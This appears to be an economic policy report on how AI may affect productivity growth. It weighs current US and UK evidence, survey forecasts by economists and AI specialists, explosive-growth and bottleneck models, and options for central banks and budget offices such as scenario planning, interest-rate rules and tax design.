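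The St. Louis Fed estimated that people used AI in 1.3% to 5.4% of working hours in late 2024. Productivity growth that year was about 1.5 percentage points above the rate of the previous cycle. To supply all of that extra growth, AI would have had to make each of those hours 28% more productive if the share was 5.4%, and 115% more productive if it was 1.3%. Randomised trials found time savings of 14% to 56%, so this is just possible at the 5.4% share. But the calculation assumes that nobody used AI before 2024 and that workers turned every minute saved into measured output. AI probably supplied a minor part of the extra growth in 2024, and it could well have supplied more since.

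#### Investment

The building boom could have raised output per hour through capital deepening, before AI made anyone more productive. But Money and Banking points out that output per hour picked up after 2023, before the investment boom, so the boom can't have started the pickup.

The data-centre boom may affect productivity in 2026. If a data centre costing $100 adds $20 of output a year, spending 0.8% of GDP on data centres would add 0.16% to annual output, before allowing for older equipment that wears out. The Minneapolis Fed found that total private investment has been roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, which suggests that capital as a whole is not growing unusually fast. But the official productivity figures leave out the output of owner-occupied houses, so a shift from building houses to building data centres raises the capital that counts towards those figures.

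#### Fewer low-paid hires

Average output per hour also rises when a firm stops hiring its least productive workers, even if nobody works faster. A firm with 90 experienced workers who each produce $50 an hour and 10 juniors who each produce $20 has an average of $47. If the firm doesn't replace one junior who leaves, the average rises by 0.6%.

The known changes in the workforce are too small and too late to explain much of the recent productivity growth. If young workers in the most exposed occupations held 2% of jobs and produced half as much as the average worker, the 13% relative fall in their employment would give a one-time increase of about 0.1% in average output per hour. Lower immigration could add perhaps 0.3% in 2025, if it meant about a million fewer people took jobs and they too would have produced half as much as average. But immigration was still high in 2024, when productivity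 grew fastest.

Just before the third-quarter figures came out, Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) suggested that weak hiring might even hold productivity back.

#### The business cycle

Philip Luck's explanation is that firms kept spare staff through the pandemic and then produced more with them as sales recovered. This fits the timing of the 2024 productivity growth better than AI does. If he is right, productivity growth should fade. So far it has slowed from 3.0% in 2024 to a little over 2%, but it has not dropped back to 1.5%.

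The comparison between cycles is also uneven because the earlier period runs from one economic peak to the next, which includes a whole recession and recovery. The current period includes the sharp recession of 2020 but not yet the next downturn, when output per hour could fall again.

#### Revisions

In March 2026, BLS (2026) cut its estimate of hours worked for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 and left output unchanged. Together with a good fourth quarter, this raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, which later fell to 2.1%. Part of the pick-up therefore appeared only in revised data, as it did in the 1990s. Revisions have made the acceleration look larger so far, but further ones could shrink it. Growth in a single quarter can change by nearly as much as the whole pick-up. BLS raised its estimate of productivity growth in the first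 quarter of 2026 from 0.3% to 0.8%.

The business cycle is the best explanation for 2024, and AI use and AI investment become more plausible explanations with each later year. None of the rival explanations is large enough to rule out a contribution from AI of two or three tenths of a percentage point a year, but the data can also be explained without one.

### What firms report

Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 70% said their firms used AI. Over 80% said it had made no difference to either productivity or employment in the previous three years.

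On average, the executives expected AI to have larger effects over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% and cutting employment by 0.7%. The productivity gain is nearly 0.5 points a year, about the same as the median published estimate for TFP. This agreement only weakly supports the estimates, because executives read the same news as forecasters and have no record of predicting AI's effects. The past gains that executives report are better evidence, and those are zero for most firms.

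Executives sound more confident when they talk to investors. Aldasoro and colleagues cite an analysis of recent earnings calls, which used a language model to read the transcripts, in which almost four in five companies described plans to automate more of their production. Listed companies are larger than most firms and have a reason to sound ambitious about AI to shareholders.

#### Why adoption rates differ so much

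Surveys put AI use at 12% of Canadian firms in 2025, but at two-thirds of firms and more than half of workers in the euro area. In the United States, they put it at no more than 5.4% of working hours in late 2024. These figures can all be right because they measure different things.

In a hypothetical economy, 90 firms have 5 employees each and 10 firms have 200 each. Nine of the small firms and nine of the large ones use AI. Half the staff in those firms use it, for two hours of a 36-hour week.

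| What the survey counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Employees whose firm uses AI | 75% |
| Employees who use AI themselves | 38% |
| Working hours with AI | 2% |

Wording and timing add to the differences. A question about any use of AI covers a manager who drafts emails with a chatbot, but a question about using AI to produce goods or services does not. Use has also spread so fast that two surveys taken a year apart measure quite different levels of use.

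The share of working hours that AI assists is the most useful measure for forecasting productivity, because it comes closest to the affected share of work in Acemoglu's formula. Money and Banking reports that a panel of experts expects AI to assist about 18% of American working hours by 2030. Multiplying that by Acemoglu's values for the labour saving (27%) and the labour share (0.535) gives a TFP gain of about 2.6% by 2030, four times his estimate for a whole decade. This calculation is generous, because AI may help with only a small part of an assisted hour. But on the same calculation, his estimate would be too low even if AI assisted only half as many hours as the experts expect.

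### How long the data need to settle it

Productivity growth varies a lot from year to year, so a small increase takes a long time to detect. If annual growth has a standard deviation of σ (roughly its typical distance from the average), and each year's variation is independent of the others, average growth over n years has a standard error of σ/√n. This is the typical gap between that average and the true long-run rate.

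By convention, a lift stands out once it is twice its standard error:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\text{lift}}\right)^2$$

With σ at 1.3 points and a lift of 0.4 points, n is (2.6/0.4)², or about 42 years.

Recent data suggest a somewhat smaller σ. Across the ten quarters from the start of 2024 to mid-2026, annualized growth in American business productivity ranged from −1.0% to 5.2%, with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points. Averaging four independent quarters halves that, so σ for a full year is about 1.0. The five British quarters in the table above also give about 1.0. Neither period includes a recession or a strong rebound like that of 2002, so 1.3 is reasonable for a longer span.

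| Lift in annual growth | Forecast of that size | Years needed if σ = 1.3 | Years needed if σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | CBO | 676 | 400 |
| 0.2 points | OBR, by 2031 | 169 | 100 |
| 0.4 points | Bank of Canada for the United States, on TFP | 42 | 25 |
| 0.6 points | The same, on output per hour | 19 | 11 |
| 1.5 points | Goldman Sachs | 3 | 2 |

The national figures will not confirm the CBO's or the OBR's assumption about AI in any useful time, but they could fairly quickly show whether a boom on the scale Goldman Sachs described had begun.

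Even these waits are too short, because the formula assumes that we know how fast productivity would have grown without AI. An analyst has to estimate that rate from an earlier period, and the estimate has its own standard error. If the earlier period is the 12 years from 2007 to 2019 and σ is 1.3, the estimate is uncertain by 0.75 points at two standard errors. A lift of 0.4 points would then never be distinguishable from noise, however many years of new data came in, and neither would the whole American pick-up of 0.6 points. A gain that builds up slowly, or that begins with the dip in the J-curve, would take longer to detect than a steady one.

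#### Shorter waits with industry and firm data

Subtracting one group of industries' growth from another's removes much of the effect of shocks that hit both, such as a recession or a change in how statisticians count hours. AI's gains should also be larger where people use it. If industries that make up a fifth of the economy produce the whole 0.4 points, their own productivity must grow 2 points a year faster. Suppose the gap between their growth and that of other industries normally varies by 3 points a year. The formula then gives (6/2)², or nine years.

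With data on thousands of firms, the wait to detect a productivity gain from AI can fall to a year. If growth in output per hour has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across firms, the difference in average growth between 2,000 firms that use AI and 2,000 that don't has a standard error of about 0.6 points. A true gain of 2 points after one year would be more than three times that standard error.

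Firm data can't easily separate the effect of AI from other differences between firms. In the survey by Yotzov, Bloom and colleagues, younger and more productive firms were the most likely to use AI, and they might have grown faster anyway. A firm that uses AI to take customers from a rival also looks more productive, but the economy gains less than the firm does. The cleanest evidence comes from companies that introduce a tool to some teams before others, as in the customer-service trial, but each result covers only one company.

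The industry evidence so far is about jobs. Aldasoro and colleagues find that between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, employment grew about 0.8 percentage points less in the American industries most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. They measure exposure by the share of data scientists on the payroll, so the most exposed industries are mostly technology and finance. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, which may explain the slower job growth as much as AI does.

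Britain should have better data in spring 2027, when the ONS plans to publish output per hour by industry using its new method. In the United States, the Census Bureau already asks about AI use every two weeks in a survey covering 1.2 million businesses, but nobody can yet match the answers to the same firms' output, prices and staff numbers. Money and Banking recommends that the Census Bureau and the agencies that measure productivity and GDP work together to link these data, and that the Fed press them to do it.

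## Planning for growth far above the baseline

The OBR's highest scenario for the next 50 years has TFP growing 1.3% a year, which would only return Britain to its rate before the 2008 financial crisis. Some economists have published models in which AI raises growth to 18% or even 30% a year. Governments and central banks can't wait for the data to show which is closer, because national statistics would take decades to confirm even the small gains in today's baselines.

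### What economists expect if AI improves quickly

The best evidence on the middle ground is a survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, it covered 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI in 2030 and forecast the US economy under each.

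- In the slow scenario, AI assists people. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and cuts years of research to months or days.

A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios described what AI could do, so respondents had to judge how fast firms would adopt it.

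The table gives the economists' median forecasts and average probabilities. They assumed no particular scenario for the last column. Growth rates are annual averages over the five years before the date.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | – |
| GDP growth, 2030 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Growth in labour productivity, 2030 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
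| Growth in labour productivity, 2050 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Workers' share of output, 2030 | 55% | 54% | 52% | 54.3% |
| Workers' share of output, 2050 | 52% | 50% | 45% | 50% |

In the rapid scenario, GDP growth reaches 3.5% a year by the late 2040s. The United States last grew faster than that over a ten-year period in 1992–2001, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own survey. The economy in 2050 would be 25% larger than in the economists' overall forecast.

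Unemployment hardly changes even then, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. The share of adults working or seeking work falls from 62.6% to 55.0% by 2050, and the researchers attribute roughly 10 million of the lost jobs to AI. A central bank that watched only the unemployment rate would miss most of the decline.

The AI specialists expected larger effects. Their median forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress were GDP growth of 5.3%, unemployment of 8% and a workers' share of 40%. The economists were also unsure of their own figures, and their 80% range for growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress ran from 1% to 7%.

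The economists' central forecast is that TFP will grow by 1.2% a year in the late 2020s and 1.5% in the late 2040s, against about 0.8% and 1.1% in the CBO's projections. This 0.4-point gap is larger than the one between the OBR's baseline and its highest scenario. Under rapid progress, the median forecasts for the late 2040s were 2.2% to 2.5%, more than a point above the CBO's.

These figures warrant caution. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI specialists, and 147 finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, though the researchers adjusted for experience and region. The survey also closed before AI companies released the models of the past nine months, so respondents might now consider faster progress more likely.

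Karger and colleagues also broke down the economists' uncertainty about growth in 2030. Only about 5% of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between AI scenarios. About 16% came from disagreement over how a given level of AI would affect growth, and most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. Cunningham, by contrast, had compared published forecasts and found that forecasters seemed to disagree mainly about how capable AI would become. Both findings are plausible, because the published models range from almost no automation to full automation, whereas the surveyed economists all considered the same three levels of AI. For planning up to 2030, though, the survey implies that even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would leave most of the uncertainty about growth unresolved.

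### Models in which growth keeps accelerating

In the Cobb–Douglas function that official forecasters use, a country that adds machines without adding workers gains less and less from each one, because each worker can use only so many. That is why growth settles at a steady rate. Now suppose AI and robots could do every job. Machines would no longer need workers, capital's exponent would rise to 1, and the function would become what economists call the AK model:

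$$Y = A \cdot K$$

If people invest a share s of output, and capital wears out at rate d, then:

$$\text{growth in } K = sA - d$$

Suppose people invest 25% of output, capital wears out at 5% a year, and the capital stock is three times annual output, so that A, the output per unit of capital, is one-third. Capital then grows by 3.3% a year. If A grows by 1% a year, output grows by 4.3% at first. A higher A also makes capital grow faster, so output growth rises to 9.7% after 50 years and 18.5% after 100.

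Growth accelerates much sooner if AI also speeds up research. If A grows by 5% a year, output growth is about 22% after 20 years. If the pace of research depends on the number of machines, which depends on past research, the growth rate in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. No real economy could grow infinitely fast, so the model must stop applying before then.

Economists still take the mechanism seriously. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed such models and found no compelling theoretical reason to dismiss ever-faster growth, according to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024). *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) reports that they think it could last until a resource such as energy or land ran short. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth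 by 2100 at roughly 50% if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

Cunningham lists specific figures from some models. In Korinek and Donghyun Suh's main scenario, machines can do all work within 20 years, and growth rises to about 18% a year. Wages fall by about 85%, because no employer would pay a worker more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. Erdil and colleagues at Epoch, an AI research organisation, built a model called GATE in which world output grows by 30% a year by 2035. Erdil says he expects such growth later than that.

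#### The bottleneck argument

The main objection is that some work will stay slow. Suppose AI does half of all work instantly and for nothing. Everyone moves to the other half, so the economy can produce twice as much, but no more, until AI learns to do some of the remaining work. If people can't make up for slow tasks by doing more of the fast ones, the limit is:

$$\text{maximum output, as a multiple of today's} = \frac{1}{1 - \text{share of work automated}}$$

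The last column spreads each gain over 20 years.

| Share of work automated | Maximum output | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.1 pp |
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5 pp |
| 80% | 5 times | 8.4 pp |
| 95% | 20 times | 16.2 pp |

The economists in the survey were cautious, as the table shows. By 2050 they expected labour productivity to grow two percentage points a year faster under rapid progress than under slow progress. Twenty years of that extra growth would raise output per hour by about 49%, which is what the formula gives for automating a third of all work. Yet in the rapid scenario AI can outperform people at most tasks. The economists must therefore expect firms to use AI for far less than it can do, or the remaining human tasks to limit growth more than the formula allows.

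As long as people still have to do a fixed share of the work, bottlenecks rule out an explosion in growth but allow several decades of very fast growth. With 95% of work automated over 20 years, growth would come close to Korinek and Suh's figure. The dispute is therefore about whether the share of work that needs people shrinks towards zero. Some surveyed economists raised physical limits, such as the years it takes to build power plants and data centres, which would slow that process even if AI could eventually do everything.

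### What central bankers have written about extreme cases

Since 2025, central bankers have discussed growth far above the baseline, but they have attached few numbers to it. Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas drew four paths for US GDP per person up to 2050 in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (June 2025). One path continues the 1.9% annual growth that the United States has averaged since 1870. In another, which they considered more reasonable, AI raises annual growth by 0.3 percentage points for ten years, enough to make Americans a few thousand dollars a year richer by 2050.

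The other two paths, the end of scarcity and human extinction, depend on a "singularity", in which AI surpasses human intelligence and changes the economy quickly and unpredictably. Wynne and Derr saw little evidence for giving either path much weight.

Their chart shows no path in between, although most serious forecasts of fast growth lie there. They took the 0.3 points from the bottom of a Goldman Sachs range of 0.3 to 3.0. At the top of that range, output per person would be about 34% higher after ten years instead of 3%. A planner needs to know what interest rates, tax revenue and pensions would look like on such a path.

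In a February 2025 speech, *Artificial Intelligence: Hypothetical Scenarios for the Future*, Fed governor Michael Barr described two scenarios without giving growth rates for either. In the incremental one, AI helps people do their current work better and the economy grows somewhat faster. In the transformative one, AI directs scientific research, which leads to new medicines, materials and robotic factories, while some jobs vanish and a few firms may dominate whole markets.

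A year later Barr replaced them with three scenarios: gradual adoption, a "jobless boom" and stalled progress. In the jobless boom, layoffs soar and a large share of people become almost unemployable. If progress stalls, perhaps because electricity or capital runs short, he expected the danger to shift from jobs to finance. He cited one estimate that AI investment would require $1 trillion of new debt over five years, and compared the risk to the financial stress that followed America's overbuilding of railways. He thought the evidence up to February 2026 fitted gradual adoption best.

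The newest statement came from the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, who opened a conference of his productivity task force in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 (Warsh (2026), in *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh*). He said AI could speed up the creation of ideas and keep growth "substantially higher than the long-run average", according to Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*. (He called AI "super intelligence", a term that federal agencies must now use under an executive order, so the phrase is no claim about how capable AI is.)

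Warsh sketched three paths, which Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) describes as illustrations rather than forecasts:

- Growth stays above its long-run average, and the country remains close to full employment.
- Growth is just as strong, but automation pushes unemployment above the level consistent with full employment.
- Returns on AI investment disappoint, share prices fall and the economy slows.

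Rugaber reports that Fed staff have begun to evaluate such scenarios. This goes further than Barr's speeches, because staff can assign growth rates, wage shares and interest rates to each scenario and work out how policy would have to respond. The Fed hasn't published any such figures.

### What past errors imply

Official forecasters missed both the acceleration in productivity growth in the late 1990s and the slowdown after 2005, and took years to recognise each. Their forecasts of annual growth in output per hour were off by about one percentage point, many times what they now allow for AI. A planning range should therefore extend at least one percentage point either side of the baseline.

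The OBR's range would include an error as large as the CBO's in 1996 if productivity fell short of the forecast, but not if productivity beat it. TFP growth is 0.8 points below the baseline in the OBR's lower scenario and 0.3 points above it in the higher one. After allowing for the extra capital that firms install, annual growth in output per hour is about 1.2 points below the baseline or 0.45 points above it. For the higher scenario to be as far from the baseline as the CBO's error, TFP growth would need to be about 1.7%.

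The OBR has some excuse, since almost all its forecasting errors have been on the optimistic side. But the ONS revision of hours worked has shrunk those errors, and Britain has not had an AI boom that would show how far growth could exceed the forecasts.

The same record does not justify raising the baseline itself, because the errors went in both directions. Errors can also last for years. Money and Banking found that every early estimate of the US output gap from 2002 to 2014 was too pessimistic, by 1.5 points on average. Such estimates eventually reflect a one-time gain in capacity, but a change in the trend can make them wrong for a decade.

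### Are today's AI figures too low?

The best argument that these forecasts are too low is that most of their inputs describe AI systems from 2023 or earlier. If AI is now cheaper, more reliable and able to do longer tasks, it can profitably do a larger share of work than those inputs imply.

The task-based formula also leaves out faster research, which could matter more. If AI made researchers 50% more productive, the cost per discovery would fall by a third. Research and development is about 3.5% of US GDP, so the formula would give a one-time TFP gain of about 1.2%. But if new ideas are the source of most TFP growth, which is roughly 1% a year, 50% more of them would at first raise that growth by as much as half a percentage point a year. Over a decade that is about 5%, four times the formula's estimate. Barr called this possibility an "invention in the method of invention". Wynne and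 Derr cited research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showing that new ideas have become harder to find, a trend that AI could help to reverse.

Those who think the figures are about right point to the time firms need to change. The AI researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but that its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Much of the economy is open-ended work, such as running a school or settling a legal dispute.

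Economists gave Warsh similar advice at the San Francisco conference. They called AI use "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). Economists in the Karger survey most often gave slow and uneven adoption as their reason for expecting modest growth despite large advances in AI. Many cited electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents.

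The evidence that forecasts rely on old inputs is the stronger of the two arguments for higher figures, because forecasters can measure new models and update their formulas now. It justifies raising the ten-year estimates by perhaps a few tenths of a point. Slow adoption is a good reason to put much of that gain in the later years. Nobody has yet measured how much AI speeds up the research that eventually raises TFP, so for now that effect belongs in a scenario.

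### Plans that don't depend on one forecast

#### Scenarios with numbers

Money and Banking recommends that the Fed's task force start by setting out a range of plausible paths and say plainly that nobody can forecast AI's eventual effect with authority. Its own three paths are based on the Karger survey. The OBR already publishes productivity scenarios, so it could add one for AI with little extra work.

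A high-growth scenario needs more than a growth rate to be useful. Suppose the OBR published a case with TFP growth of 2%, a point above its baseline. Output per hour would grow by about 3% a year once investment caught up. The scenario would also have to state what governments did with the extra revenue and how much income moved from wages to profits, since both affect debt.

If growth stays ordinary, the downsides of having planned for much faster growth are the staff time used and some political risk. A minister who wants to spend more could quote the high case as if it were a forecast. Publishing a stalled case beside it, as Barr and Warsh both do in their speeches, and attaching rough probabilities would make this harder to do.

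#### Indicators agreed in advance

Productivity statistics would be slow to show a shift to much faster growth. Labour productivity grows 1.2 percentage points a year faster by 2030 in the economists' rapid scenario than in their slow one, and by the detection formula in the previous section, that difference would take about five years to show clearly. Money and Banking proposes that the Fed name in advance the evidence most likely to show which path the economy is on, then report on it on a set schedule. Two other quantities forecast in the survey differ widely between scenarios and can already be measured.

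| In 2030 | 2024 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of working hours that AI assists | 3.35% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 1% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% |

If use grew in a straight line, AI would assist about 6% of working hours by late 2027 in the slow scenario, 8% in the moderate one and 14% in the rapid one. A central bank or budget office could commit to reviewing its productivity assumption if the share passed, say, 11% by then. Money and Banking recommends regular reporting but not an automatic review, and without one an institution can keep finding reasons to wait. A separate panel of experts expects the share to reach 18% by 2030, about halfway between the moderate and rapid scenarios.

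The indicators have problems of their own. The 2024 figure is the midpoint of an estimate that ran from 1.3% to 5.4%, and an error that wide in 2027 would cover more than one scenario. Heavy electricity use could mean that AI companies are training larger models, not that other firms are getting more done. The workers' share of output could also give a false alarm, since its record low in mid-2026, which higher energy prices partly explain, is already near the rapid scenario's 52% for 2030. (The survey may have used a slightly different measure.)

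A reading should therefore lead to a review, not an automatic change in the forecast. If growth stays ordinary, the result is a few unnecessary reviews and some spending on better surveys. The St. Louis Fed already measures AI-assisted hours, and Money and Banking recommends that it do so on a regular schedule. Private funding for the panel that tracks experts' beliefs ends in 2028, so the Fed may also have to decide whether to pay for a successor.

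#### Interest rates that rely less on potential output

Central banks have a further option, which is to lean less on estimates they can't check. A standard rule for setting interest rates is:

$$\text{rate} = \text{neutral rate} + \text{inflation} + 0.5 \times (\text{inflation} - 2) + 0.5 \times \text{output gap}$$

If the bank misjudges the output gap by 1.2 points, the average revision in the American data, the rule puts the interest rate 0.6 points off. Money and Banking, drawing on work by Athanasios Orphanides and John Williams, suggests studying a "difference rule", which sets the change in the rate instead. A simple version, applied once a year, is:

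$$\text{change in rate} = 0.5 \times (\text{inflation} - 2) + 0.5 \times (\text{GDP growth} - \text{potential growth})$$

Under the difference rule, the bank doesn't need to know the level of potential output or the neutral rate, but it still needs to know potential growth, which AI may change. If AI adds 0.4 points to potential growth and the bank doesn't notice, the rule raises the rate by 0.2 points too much every year. After three years the error is 0.6 points, as large as under the standard rule, unless falling inflation has corrected it. The difference rule therefore helps more with a one-time gain than with a lasting rise in growth.

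The rule's drawback in an ordinary economy is that it calls for higher rates when GDP recovers quickly after a recession, even if many people are still out of work. Money and Banking recommends studying the rule alongside other methods. It also recommends that the Fed publish the past errors in its estimates of potential output and the neutral rate next to each new estimate. This would take almost no effort and would discourage people from treating the estimates as facts.

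#### Budgets that wait for the money

In its current budget plans, the British government is in effect counting on an average of about £8–10 billion a year from AI. A cautious rule would make ministers meet their borrowing target without that money and use any gain that did arrive to reduce debt. The OBR doesn't give policy advice, but its calculations support such a rule, and it stresses the value of reducing debt between economic shocks.

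The OBR's 50-year baseline also assumes no shocks. When the OBR added a major shock every nine years, the recent frequency, to a scenario with a weaker starting position, debt ended up about 50% of GDP higher. An increase of that size would cancel about two-fifths of the debt reduction in the higher-productivity scenario, even if governments saved the extra revenue.

If AI adds nothing to growth, the rule will have saved the government from an £8–10 billion shortfall. If the OBR is right about AI, taxes will have been higher or spending lower than necessary by about 0.3% of GDP a year. Lower spending would hurt people who needed public services, though the state would owe less. If growth turns out far above the baseline, the government could cut taxes or spend more a few years later, which is much easier than withdrawing tax cuts or spending it has already promised.

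#### Taxes that depend less on wages

In the economists' rapid scenario, workers' share of output falls by about ten points by 2050. If ten points of GDP moved from wages to profits, the US government would lose revenue worth about 1.6% of GDP a year at 2026 tax rates. Revenue in dollars would still be higher because the economy would be larger. But revenue would grow more slowly than the economy, while the cost of pensions and public sector pay would tend to keep up with it.

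Karger and colleagues review several policy proposals. Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider argued in 2018 that governments should tax income from capital at the same rate as income from work, partly because present rules encourage firms to automate more than they otherwise would. Spencer Bastani and Daniel Waldenström (2024) concluded that taxes on capital become more important as the wage base shrinks, though they are hard to enforce when capital can move abroad. Korinek and Anthropic have each set out more ambitious policies, including state investment funds, for different degrees of disruption.

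In 2026, US federal taxes take about 27% of wages and 12% of corporate profits, before shareholders pay tax on dividends. A single rate of about 24% on both would raise roughly the same money today, and revenue would then stay the same if income shifted from wages to profits. But the tax on profits would double, and if growth stayed ordinary, firms would invest less at home, which would slow growth in output per hour.

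A tax on AI's electricity use would do much less harm but raise very little. The survey included a tax of $50 per megawatt-hour on heavy users, which almost half of the economists opposed. Even if AI used 7.4% of America's electricity, its share in the rapid scenario, the tax would raise about $15 billion a year at today's total consumption, or 0.05% of GDP.

Consumption taxes are a middle course, because people pay them whether their money comes from wages or dividends. In Britain, value added tax raises about 7% of GDP, compared with 18.5% from income tax and National Insurance. But richer people save more of their income, so a consumption tax would miss part of the gains to owners of capital and take a larger share of income from poorer households.

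Retraining was the most popular response to AI among economists in the Karger survey. Almost 72% supported giving displaced workers up to $25,000 a year for it, funded by a small payroll tax. They expected the programme to raise the share of adults in the labour force by half a percentage point in normal conditions and by a full point under rapid progress. But under rapid progress, a payroll tax would also raise less for each dollar of output. A government could instead fund the programme from general taxation, which would cost the same if growth stays ordinary.
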